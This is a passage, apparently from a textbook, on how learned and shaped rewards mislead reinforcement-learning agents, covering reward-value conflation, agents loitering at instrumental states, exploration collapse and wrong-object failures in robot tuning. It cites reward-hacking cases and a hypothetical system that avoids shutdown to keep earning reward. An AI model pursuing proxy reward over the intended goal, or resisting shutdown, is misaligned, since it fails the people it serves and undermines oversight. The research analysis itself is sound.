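Giving a reward only once can, like using potentials, be a safe way to reward an agent before it reaches the goal. The calculations above assume that the robot can collect d repeatedly. If it receives 0.3 only on its first arrival at the sink, it gains nothing by staying.

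Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, studied subgoals that an agent can reach at most once per episode, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door that stays unlocked. They measured learning by the number of rounds of value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of neighboring states. With a reward only at the goal, each round carries the reward's effect one step further back, so the agent needs as many rounds as there are steps between start and goal. If all routes pass through the same subgoals in the same order, rewarding those subgoals cuts the number of rounds to the number of steps in the longest gap between consecutive rewards. In one small maze, it fell from 8 to 3. The proofs cover only environments in which each action has a predictable result.

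They compare both types of reward in a small game of Pacman. Pacman wins by eating every pellet before a ghost catches him, and he can eat each pellet only once. In all four versions, the reward was 10 for winning and −10 for losing.

| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | Wins after 1,000 training episodes | Wins after 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% | 98.4% |
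| 10 | 0 | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 12.9% |

In Zhai and colleagues' Pacman experiments, rewarding the agent for pellets made learning much faster, but adding a reward for survival, which it could collect at every step, nearly stopped it from winning. They report that Pacman concentrated on dodging the ghost until the ghost caught him. The win rate was still rising when training stopped, so slow learning may account for part of the difference.

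One-time rewards can still change the route. In a maze with several locked doors, the agent received a reward of 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened. When the reward for reaching the goal was 10, the agent learned a route of 24 steps that passed more doors than necessary. When it was 1,000, the agent came close to the shortest route of 12 steps. The agent reached the goal every time in both cases, so the key and door rewards only delayed it.

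Zhai and colleagues give an example of a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. The goal gives a reward of 10, a state on the way gives 100 per visit, and γ is 0.9, so the agent never leaves that state. They recommend keeping such rewards small relative to the goal's. In their example, the loitering threshold for an agent one step from the goal is 1, and any larger repeatable reward would keep it from finishing. They see the same principle in a reward function for the video game Dota 2, which gave 5 for winning, 2.25 or more for destroying a tower, and only 0.006 for gaining gold.

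A learned reward function cannot easily give a reward only once. The function r̂(s, g) takes only the current state and the goal as input, so it returns the same 0.3 each time the robot is at the sink. In Pacman, the state records which pellets are left, but a camera image of a robot at a sink doesn't show whether the robot has already received the reward for being there.

### Mistaking value for reward

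A high score at the sink may reflect V*(s), the value of the state under the best policy, rather than the true reward r(s). This difference is harmless if the engineer uses V* as a potential. Ng and colleagues recommended doing so because V* contains the information an agent needs to act well. But *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that, in practice, one must already have solved the task to know V*.

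Paying V* directly as a reward is another matter. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens when a learned reward mixes the two. They call a reward function r̂ a conflation of reward and value if, after suitable shifting and rescaling, it is a weighted average:

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

Here c is positive and k is any constant. The weight β, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. When β = 1, the learned reward ranks outcomes exactly as V* does.

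Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. From there it can reach an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else and has a reward of −1. The third state is the terminal goal, which is what people actually want and has a large reward M. The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay". Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε per step. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. It can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but not at the terminal goal.

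The task never ends, and people want the highest average reward per step. With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

In a task without discounting or an end, V* measures how much more total reward an agent will collect by starting in one state rather than another. Starting at the instrumental goal saves 15 steps of waiting, each worth 1.12, so its value is 16.76 higher than the common state's. The last column shows a blend with β = 0.15.

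| State | True reward r | Value V*, relative to the common state | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 1.66 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.83 |

The blended reward is still almost twelve times as high at the terminal goal as at the instrumental goal. But an agent that keeps moving receives 1.66 + 19.83 over 17 steps, an average of 1.26, while one that stays at the instrumental goal receives 1.66 at every step. Staying is now the best policy under the blended reward, although its average true reward is −1, the lowest possible. With these numbers, the best policy changes at a β of about 0.13.

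Their first theorem states that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For example, with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a β of about 0.002 is enough. A larger goal reward makes it more valuable to be one step from the goal, and conflation adds more of that value to the reward for standing there. A smaller ε makes each return to the goal slower, so a reward received at every step has more time to add up to more than the goal's reward.

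### How human comparisons can produce a value function

Marklund and colleagues' second theorem explains how such a blend can arise without any errors in the data. When people compare two short clips, they may consider what is likely to happen next as well as what they have seen. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding V* of a clip's final state to the sum of its true rewards. The usual learning method assumes instead that people compare only the rewards within the clips.

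Two one-step clips both start with the robot in the hallway holding the cup. The robot steps to the sink in the first and into a bedroom in the second. Neither clip contains any true reward, but a judge prefers the first because the cup is nearly delivered. Since both clips start in the same state, the probability of this choice depends only on V*(sink) − V*(bedroom). The learner models the choice using r̂(sink) − r̂(bedroom), and it fits the data best when the two differences are equal. If such comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain, then with unlimited data r̂ equals V* plus a constant. The learner therefore arrives at β = 1 by following its procedure correctly.

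By their third theorem, this learned reward makes staying at the instrumental goal the best policy in the three-state world for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With ε = 1/15, M only has to exceed 1.08, so the disaster no longer requires an extreme environment. The theorem covers only comparisons of single steps, though Marklund and colleagues say that longer clips would produce some mixture of reward and value, with the same severe result.

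A different choice of network inputs can lead to a much safer reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best one. They show that the usual method then learns an estimate of the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

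where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. With γ = 0.99, letting go at the sink scores 0 and holding on for another step scores −0.01. An agent that maximizes these scores lets go. They are exactly the rewards that result from using V* as a potential, so the best policies stay the same.

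As accounts of human judgment, regret and the model of Marklund and colleagues imply the same choices if both clips start in the same state and actions have predictable results. The scores they give each clip differ only by the value of the starting state, which cancels when the clips are compared. But Knox and colleagues let the learned function depend on both the state and the action, while Marklund and colleagues let it depend only on the state. Because of this difference, the same answers from the same people can produce a harmless or a disastrous reward.

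The harmless version is fragile because it relies on the best action scoring exactly 0. Suppose the learned scores are all too high by 0.2, so that letting go earns 0.20 and holding on earns 0.19. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this constant error. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring action still lets go, but one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the total holds on forever and collects 19. Knox and colleagues find that the damage from errors in the estimate depends on the largest total an agent can collect in a loop, a path that ends in the state where it started. They recommend choosing the highest-scoring action directly instead of using reinforcement learning. Marklund and colleagues report that, in their experiments, agents that maximized the approximate advantage as a reward did poorly in a set of tasks with an end.

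### Stuck on a ladder

For evidence from a more complex environment, Marklund and colleagues cite *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A network learned the reward from comparisons between 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The network's input included the screen but not the agent's actions.

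In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but one trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in the conference version of their paper, note that in a video of this agent the learned reward rises as it climbs. By their account, the agent can finish the level only once but can collect the reward for the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and kept collecting learned reward without catching the suspect. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the network also rewarded near misses. Marklund and colleagues regard rewarding near misses as a separate problem.

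These cases fit the theory, but they don't show that people's expectations caused the off-goal rewards. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that compared clips by the true game score. The program did not account for expected future rewards, so the second theorem cannot explain a reward learned from its answers. Another possible cause is that the network learns only from totals over 25 steps. The moments just before a reward appear in the same clips as the reward and may receive part of the credit. Nobody measured β in these games either, and Marklund and colleagues infer the conflation from how the learned reward behaves.

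The standard training procedure also offers some protection, because annotators keep comparing new clips from the current policy. If the agent lingers on a ladder, the new clips show it, and the annotators' comparisons can then lower the reward there. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when they stopped updating the reward model.

### Where the three-state result applies

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. The agent cannot visit high-reward states often, and it can often visit some states that have a high value but a reward well below average. They suggest that tasks outside games may have both properties. In one hypothetical case, an AI therapist learns its reward from transcripts of treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and never builds up to longer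 periods, because a cured patient would bring no further reward. In another, people want a system to shut down, but it earns reward for each step towards shutting down, so it stays on to repeat those steps.

Many robot tasks lack the first property, or can be designed to lack it. For example, the robot might be able to stay at the goal and earn 1 for every step that the cup remains in the sink. The goal then has both the highest reward and the highest value, so any weighted average of the two is also highest there, and delivering the cup remains the best policy. If reaching the goal ends the episode instead, the three-state example doesn't apply directly, but the low loitering threshold still applies.

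The formal results cover only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also consider their definition too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value.

Using average reward also matters, because it does not discount future rewards. Suppose the agent starts at the instrumental goal with the blended rewards from the table. With γ = 0.99, staying there has a return of 166 and moving on has a return of 143, so the agent stays. With γ = 0.9, staying has a return of 16.6 and moving on has a return of 28.0, so the agent goes on to the terminal goal.

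## How a learner gets stuck when the goal still pays most

An engineer can make reaching the goal the best policy under r̂, for example by continuing to give reward after the robot reaches it. The robot may still end up holding the cup at the sink, because a learning algorithm improves its current policy using the rewards that policy has collected so far, rather than working out the best policy directly. A robot that has never put the cup in the sink has received no reward for the goal, so the 0.3 is the highest reward it has received.

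### How exploration shrinks

Suppose the robot again receives a single reward, for the state in which the episode ends: 1 for the cup in the sink, 0.3 for the cup in the gripper and 0 for the cup on the floor. Let p be the probability that the robot lets go and q the probability that the cup then lands in the sink. The expected reward is

(1 − p) · 0.3 + p · q

A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions in whatever direction raises the expected reward. For a network that chooses between two actions in the usual way, the push towards letting go is proportional to

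p · (1 − p) · (q − 0.3)

If q starts at 0.2, the push is negative, so the robot lets go less often and gets less practice. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the robot goes from 50 releases per hundred episodes to one, so q hardly improves. Even if practice on another task raised q to 0.5, the robot would recover slowly, because the factor p · (1 − p) is 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. A robot that started with q = 0.4 would have learned the task from the same reward.

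Methods that learn values can fail in the same way. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, gives an example small enough to solve exactly. Q-learning estimates the return for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. In the example, a pit lies four steps from the start and the goal lies eight steps away. With γ = 0.95, the pit is the best destination only if its reward exceeds 7.774. At a reward of 5, the best policy goes to the goal, for a return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit, but the trained agent went to the pit. Falling in ends the episode, so the agent seldom reached the goal, and the goal's value seldom spread back to the start. *Q-Learning Lab* warns instructors not to call this reward hacking, because the goal was still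 the best destination.

An agent can also get stuck when nothing ends the episode early. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) describes a grid of three columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom of the middle column, moves up one row per step and chooses only whether to go left, right or straight on. The left-hand column gives a reward of 2 on the way and then 5 per step at the top. The right-hand column gives a reward of −1 at first, then 15, and then 20 per step at the top. With γ = 0.9, the return is 34.43 for always going left and 142.47 for always going right.

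Suppose an agent that goes left in every state tries going right once, on its first step. It receives a penalty of 1, turns back to the left and misses the reward of 2, for a return of about 31.9. Going right looks like a mistake unless the agent also changes what it does in the right-hand column. But an agent that always goes left never visits that column, so it never learns to act differently there.

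Once an agent has settled on such a policy, its exploration tends to shrink further. *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (2026) explains how, using a robot that must pick up a peg and align it with a socket. The robot receives separate rewards for approaching the peg, closing the gripper, gaining height and aligning. A critic network predicts the return from each state, and training reinforces actions that turn out better than predicted. When every attempt ends in the same partial solution, the critic predicts the return correctly and the differences between predicted and actual returns shrink to noise, so the batch provides no evidence that one action was better than another.

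Meanwhile, training reduces the random variation in the robot's actions. Engineers usually add an entropy bonus, a reward for unpredictable actions, but here it is too weak to offset the reduction. With less variation, the robot finds no new rewards that would counter the trend, so its actions keep narrowing. A larger bonus adds randomness everywhere, so an increase big enough to help the robot discover the next stage also makes it worse at the stages it has mastered. If the robot knocks the peg over while exploring, the critic also lowers its estimates for the surrounding states, which discourages a route whose actions were mostly right.

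*ENVS* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate graphical interfaces, cites experiments with four common policy-gradient methods in which updates kept reducing the policy's entropy. The reductions compound because each update uses actions sampled from a policy that earlier updates have already narrowed.

But an agent can act randomly and still explore very little. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested agents in MysteryPath, a game in which the agent has to find a hidden path and falls if it steps off. With a reward only for success, two of the network designs succeeded in 55–60% of episodes. The researchers then subtracted 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best policy stayed the same. Yet success fell to zero for every design. The agents stopped falling, stayed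 on squares they had found to be safe and used up all 128 steps. Their actions remained highly random, so the problem would not have shown up in a graph of entropy.

The penalty had much the same effect as a small reward for staying on the safe squares. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states restored success to its earlier level, even when the bonus was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty. In another task the same penalty did no harm, because the agent had nowhere to stay without being penalized.

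### The same rewards with an exact planner and a learner

These examples use rewards that people wrote by hand. Fu and colleagues ran an early test with learned rewards. It is unusually informative because they gave each reward to both an exact planner and a learner. They built 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. The agent had to go somewhere in 697 of the tasks and move an object in the other 716. They trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in new houses. The agent could step forward, turn left, turn right or interact with an object, and it had 30 steps.

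The reward network received the command and four small images, one for each compass direction. The images showed each object's category, without natural lighting or texture. Fu and colleagues learned one reward from demonstrations, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For comparison, they fitted another directly to the true reward, which was 10 for completing the task. Engineers do not have the true reward in practice, so this second version serves as an upper bound.

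The planner used the layout of each house to compute the best policy for each reward. The learner, a DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), had to find the rewards by trial and error, sometimes taking a random action to explore. Random actions almost never completed a task, so Fu and colleagues also ran the DQN with a potential-based shaping term.

| Reward | Method | Training tasks | New tasks | New houses |
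|---|---|---|---|---|
| From demonstrations | Exact planning | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| From demonstrations | DQN with shaping | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| From demonstrations | DQN without shaping | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Fitted to the true reward | Exact planning | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Fitted to the true reward | DQN with shaping | 54.7% | 58.9% | 57.5% |
| Fitted to the true reward | DQN without shaping | 7.5% | 8.3% | 9.2% |

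Without shaping, the DQN did about equally badly with both rewards because it rarely reached the goal. An agent that picks among four actions at random completes a specific sequence of ten actions about once in a million attempts.

With shaping, the two rewards gave very different results. Exact planning shows that the reward learned from demonstrations more often had the wrong best policy, which explains part of the gap, but something else was also limiting the learner. If the best policy were the only difference, we would expect the DQN's success on training tasks to fall from 54.7% to about 42%, in proportion to the planner's, but it fell to 12.9%. The DQN's success with this reward also stayed nearly constant across the three sets of tasks, while the planner's dropped by almost half.

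Fu and colleagues looked for the cause in maps of the learned rewards. When the task was to bring a fruit bowl to the bathroom, the values computed from the learned reward led the agent to the bowl and, after it picked the bowl up, to the bathroom. But the rewards learned from demonstrations also contained noise and small artifacts. Fu and colleagues believe the DQN settles on these because it may never reach the large reward at the goal.

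Rewarding the agent at the drop-off place before it puts the object down is a more serious error, and it seems to have affected the planner too. With the fitted reward, the planner did better at carrying than at navigation in all three sets of tasks, by 2 to 15.5 percentage points. Switching to the reward learned from demonstrations lowered its success at carrying by 23 percentage points on training tasks, 26 on new tasks and 38.5 in new houses, compared with 15, 19 and 23 points for navigation. These losses support the researchers' explanation better than the raw success rates do. But carrying tasks also require the network to recognise both an object and a destination, so the drop-off error may not account for the whole difference.

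The experiment cannot show that the artifacts caused the DQN's failures, because no run removed them. A direct test would keep the large learned reward at the goal, set all smaller rewards to zero and train the DQN again. The two rewards may also have differed in scale, and a DQN with the same settings may learn better with one scale than with the other. The fitted reward approximates a reward of 10, whereas demonstrations determine the scale only through how consistently the expert acts.

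Fu and colleagues describe the shaping term's potential as the optimal value function, but they do not say whether they computed it from the true reward or from each learned reward. If they used the true reward, shaping drew the agent towards the real goal and left the artifacts in place, which fits their explanation. If they used the learned reward, the shaped reward was 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every worse one. In that case, the artifacts could not have trapped the agent, and the gap would need a different explanation.

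### Distance rewards and anti-goals

A reward can trap a learner without any errors from a network. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues calculated the reward from the exact distance d between the agent's final state and the goal:

r̃(s, g) = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and −d(s, g) otherwise

Here δ is how close the agent must come to the goal to succeed. The goal gives the highest reward, but the agent may have to move away from it before it can reach it. In the researchers' toy task, the agent moves along a bent circular track for five steps. From its starting position, small improvements lead to a local optimum, a point that is close to the goal in a straight line but far from it along the track. The researchers call a local optimum stable if training leads every policy in some surrounding region to it. Moving the policy slightly away from a stable optimum does not help, because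 further training brings it back.

Their remedy begins with an anti-goal, ḡ, which is a state that the agent should avoid. The reward for success remains 1, and the reward everywhere else becomes

r′(s, g, ḡ) = min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

Suppose the trap is 3 metres from the goal, and a point on the route round to the goal is 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the trap. The distance reward is −3 at the trap and −5 at the other point, so the agent stays in the trap. With the trap as the anti-goal, the reward stays at −3 there but rises to −1 at the other point, so training pushes the agent onwards. In the toy task, this change was enough for the agent to learn quickly.

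Someone has to know where the trap is to place the anti-goal. A fixed anti-goal can also create new local optima. The formula gives a reward of 0 to every off-goal state that is at least as close to the goal as to the anti-goal. The agent gets no guidance among those states, because a dead end has the same reward as the last step before the goal.

Sibling Rivalry, the full method, therefore moves the anti-goal as the policy changes. The agent makes two attempts from the same start, and each attempt's final state becomes the anti-goal for the other. If both attempts end in the same trap, neither gains anything from its anti-goal, but an attempt that ends elsewhere gains from it. The update also excludes the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless that attempt succeeded or ended within a distance ε of the other. If the update always included the closer attempt, training would keep reinforcing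 attempts that lead into the trap.

The researchers tested Sibling Rivalry in a 10-by-10-unit maze, with five training runs for each method. PPO with the plain distance reward learned to enter a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal. PPO with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs. Hindsight Experience Replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the states they reached as goals, succeeded in one of five.

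A learner can also get stuck when there is no wall in its way. In another task, the agent moved around a grid of 13 by 13 squares and had to switch squares on to copy a pattern. The distance was the number of wrong squares, and a good policy never has to increase it. But if 20 of the 169 squares belong to the pattern, switching on a random square is right only 12% of the time and increases the distance by 0.76 on average. Agents with the plain distance reward learned not to switch anything on. In a Minecraft building task, agents with the same reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. The robot at the sink avoids letting go for the same reason.

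How well Sibling Rivalry works depends on ε. In the maze, low values made the agent explore without much progress, and high values sent it back to the corridor at the top. The more misleading the distance was, the narrower the range of values that worked. The method also needs a correct test for success. If a learned classifier gives a reward of 1 for a cup held over the sink, an anti-goal cannot push the robot away, because the correction applies only to states that the classifier labels as failures.

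An agent can also stop short because the reward near the goal is too flat. Nakshbandi and colleagues show one maze episode in which an agent with the original, dense encoder came within a few metres of the goal. Its estimated value then fluctuated without a clear trend, and the agent wandered in and out of the goal room until time ran out. With the sparser encoder, the value rose steadily as the agent approached, and the agent reached the goal. These agents stop learning once they receive the task, so shrinking exploration cannot explain the difference.

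### False positives in Montezuma's Revenge

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tests simulated language rewards in Montezuma's Revenge and maps the agents' movements. Among agents given the bonus for unfamiliar states, those with no language reward succeeded in every run, while those rewarded for near misses or for steps taken out of order learned more slowly and succeeded less often. The researchers treat having no language reward as the extreme case of false negatives, in which the model misses every completed instruction, and by that reading missing every success did much less harm than rewarding some failures.

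Even a correct reward can keep an agent on an expert's inferior route. The maps show that agents without a language reward found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, while those with the strict reward, given only for completed instructions, took the longer route that the instructions described. This may explain why PPO learned more slowly with the strict reward alone (a learning speed of 0.287) than with the exploration bonus alone (0.550).

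The near-miss version gave a small reward anywhere within a fixed radius of the target. Its map resembled the strict version's but showed more visits to dead ends, including falls from cliffs. A falling agent can pass close enough to a target to collect the reward. When the reward did not depend on the order of the steps, agents gathered near the locked door by the start, although they would have earned more by completing every step.

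In a further experiment, the agent could collect rewards of 0.1 only once at each place. Such rewards give it no reason to stay, but they can still slow learning. In one version, the researchers removed the correct reward from a given percentage of the rewarded places. In the other, they kept all the correct rewards and added false ones over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards reduced the final score more, but 10% of a map contains far more places than 10% of the few that carry a reward. The experiment therefore shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few missing ones, but it does not compare the two kinds of error one for one.

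The researchers also give a theoretical argument. Correct intermediate rewards help because an agent without them searches almost at random, and the time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance. A distance of 10 takes about 100 units of time, but five separate stretches of 2 take about 20. To analyse false rewards, the researchers treat the learned reward as an estimate of the best return still available from each state. If the estimates are suitably cautious, the loss they can cause has a known limit, but a single overestimate can break the condition for that limit. The possible loss then depends on which states the policy visits, and training may draw the policy towards the overestimated ones. Because the argument concerns upper limits, it shows that false positives could slow learning more but not that they must.

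### A reward that pays less often

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* proposes a reward called BiMI, short for "binary mutual information", to limit this damage. A vision-language model scores how well the agent's behaviour matches the current instruction. BiMI replaces the continuous score with a single payment when the score passes a threshold, and it reduces that payment if the model has recently been reporting success often:

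reward = max(1 − f, 0) if the score passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here f is the share of time steps at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled during the previous round of training. If the model classified "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 70% of time steps, the reward falls to 0.3. The researchers set the threshold using genuine matches, aiming for at least 90% of them to pass. This restricts how many successes the model rejects but sets no fixed limit on how many failures it accepts.

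They tested BiMI in Montezuma's Revenge, a Minigrid navigation task and the survival game Crafter. The table shows results for Pixl2R, a reward model that rates the current video frame. DEIR is a bonus for exploring. The scores combine the success rates on all instructions, and higher is better.

| Added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
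| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, adding the original learned reward to DEIR cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3, so a good exploration method did not protect the agent from a bad reward. DEIR with BiMI avoided this drop but scored only slightly higher than DEIR alone. The benefit of combining them was clearest in Montezuma's Revenge, where BiMI and DEIR together scored 0.267 and neither scored above 0.174 alone.

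BiMI did not work in Crafter, where every version with a learned reward scored lower than PPO without one. An agent in this game has to eat and drink repeatedly, and BiMI gives less reward for frequent events. The version with a one-time reward but no such reduction scored 10.7. The instructions also suited the game poorly, since they prescribed a fixed order of steps and did not cover events such as a zombie attack. False positives may therefore explain only part of the failure, especially since 98% of the Crafter model's positive judgements on test data were correct.

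### Partial credit for coding agents

Rewards for incomplete work can also fail when a programmer writes them by hand. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model to fix software bugs. The model worked on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public code repositories. It ran commands in a sealed environment, and the true measure of success was whether the project's tests passed.

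At first, Verma rewarded the model only for passing tests. Within about 30 training steps, the policy's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens (short pieces of text). The algorithm learned by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it had nothing to learn from when all of them failed. In later runs, Verma added partial credit based on length, the commands the model ran, the output it produced and its changes to the code. Together with several other changes, this kept training stable for 146 steps. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model did not learn to fix more bugs. Verma concludes that the partial credit rewarded the model for being active rather than for fixing bugs.

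Changing the code is a step towards fixing a bug, much as reaching the sink is a step towards delivering the cup. But a policy is only a local optimum if a much better one is available, and Verma doubts that one was. The book also lists the rarity of successes, the small number of tasks and the model's limited ability as causes. In the house experiment, exact planning proved that far more successful policies existed under the same reward, but Verma had no equivalent test.

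The average reward does not quite fit Verma's explanation either. If the model had been getting better at collecting credit for activity, its reward should have risen, but it fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146. The model may have reached its usual level of activity very early, or training may have been changing it very little. Training a model that already fixes more of these bugs with the same partial credit would help show whether the reward was misleading or the task was too hard.

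## Tuning a trained policy against a reward model that passes its checks

A policy trained on demonstrations already succeeds in some episodes, so a robot that starts from one needs to search much less for the goal. Training on r̂ only has to make success more frequent. But such a policy also fails in several ways, and a learned reward may give higher rewards to some failures than to others. Training can make the higher-reward failures more frequent too, even while the success rate rises.

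### How a KL penalty reweights the initial policy

Engineers who tune a trained policy can penalize it for drifting away from its starting point. A common measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) over the attempts τ that the new policy π makes, where π₀ is the initial policy. Training then maximizes

average of r̂(τ) − β · KL(π, π₀)

A large β keeps the policy close to π₀, and a small β lets it pursue reward more freely. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another gains nothing, so r̂(τ) − β · log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) must have the same value for every attempt. Solving for π(τ) gives

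π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r̂(τ) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy therefore makes the same attempts as the initial one, in different proportions.

In an invented example, a robot has to open a specified drawer out of several. Initially it succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and fails in some other way in 69%. The reward model gives each success 0.8, each wrong drawer 0.7 and each other failure 0.2.

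| | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| Best policy at β = 0.2 | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Best policy at β = 0.05 | 90% | 10% | under 0.1% |

For β = 0.5, the weights are 0.17 · e^1.6 = 0.84, 0.14 · e^1.4 = 0.57 and 0.69 · e^0.4 = 1.03. Each outcome's share is its weight divided by the sum of the three. The reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly, but wrong-drawer attempts become twice as common before they decline.

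As β falls, an outcome's share grows for as long as its score is above the policy's average score. The average starts at 0.37, below the wrong drawer's score of 0.7, so the share of wrong-drawer attempts grows at first. By β = 0.2 the average has reached 0.7, and as β falls further, that share shrinks while the share of successes keeps growing. If the reward model scored the wrong drawer at 0.9 instead, the success rate would still rise at first, to 31% at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.05 it would be down to 14%, and wrong-drawer attempts would make up 86%.

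Real attempts with the same outcome get different scores, so each outcome's weight is the average of exp(r̂ / β) over its attempts. This average depends mostly on the outcome's mean score when β is large, and on its few highest-scoring attempts when β is small.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found this pattern in a simulated robot. The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Success meant opening the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

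The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that produces short sequences of actions by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. The researchers first trained it on demonstrations and then tuned it with PPO for 5,040 episodes per run. In the main experiment, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames of the episode. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward computed from the simulator's state, which was the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. They tested each policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

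The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points. Each change is an average over five runs for Robometer and the simulator's reward, and over three runs for each of the others.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
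| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both successes and wrong-object failures. The rate of wrong-object failures was 9.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. Since the runs shared an initial policy, task and training algorithm, the difference must come from the reward. An engineer watching only the success rate would have seen it rise from about 17% to 27% and would have had little reason to investigate.

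The drawer experiment shows that Robometer has the same weakness with wrong objects that Liang and colleagues found in RoboReward. Robometer's published recipe gives the robot a penalty of 1 per step, adds the predicted progress and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes. The robot would therefore have received about 60 fewer step penalties for opening the wrong drawer than for opening the right one.

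The researchers repeated the experiment from a second policy that had already trained on both reward models. Robometer again raised both success (by 8.4 points) and wrong-object failures (by 3.8), while a reward based on the simulator's state raised only success. The researchers also compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Training with Robometer had mostly turned attempts that achieved little into attempts that opened either the right drawer or a wrong one. Over the five Robometer runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from successes to wrong-object failures, and 50 changed the other way.

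They then ran policies from the main experiment on a physical Franka robot, using a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. None of the policies received further training on the robot. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

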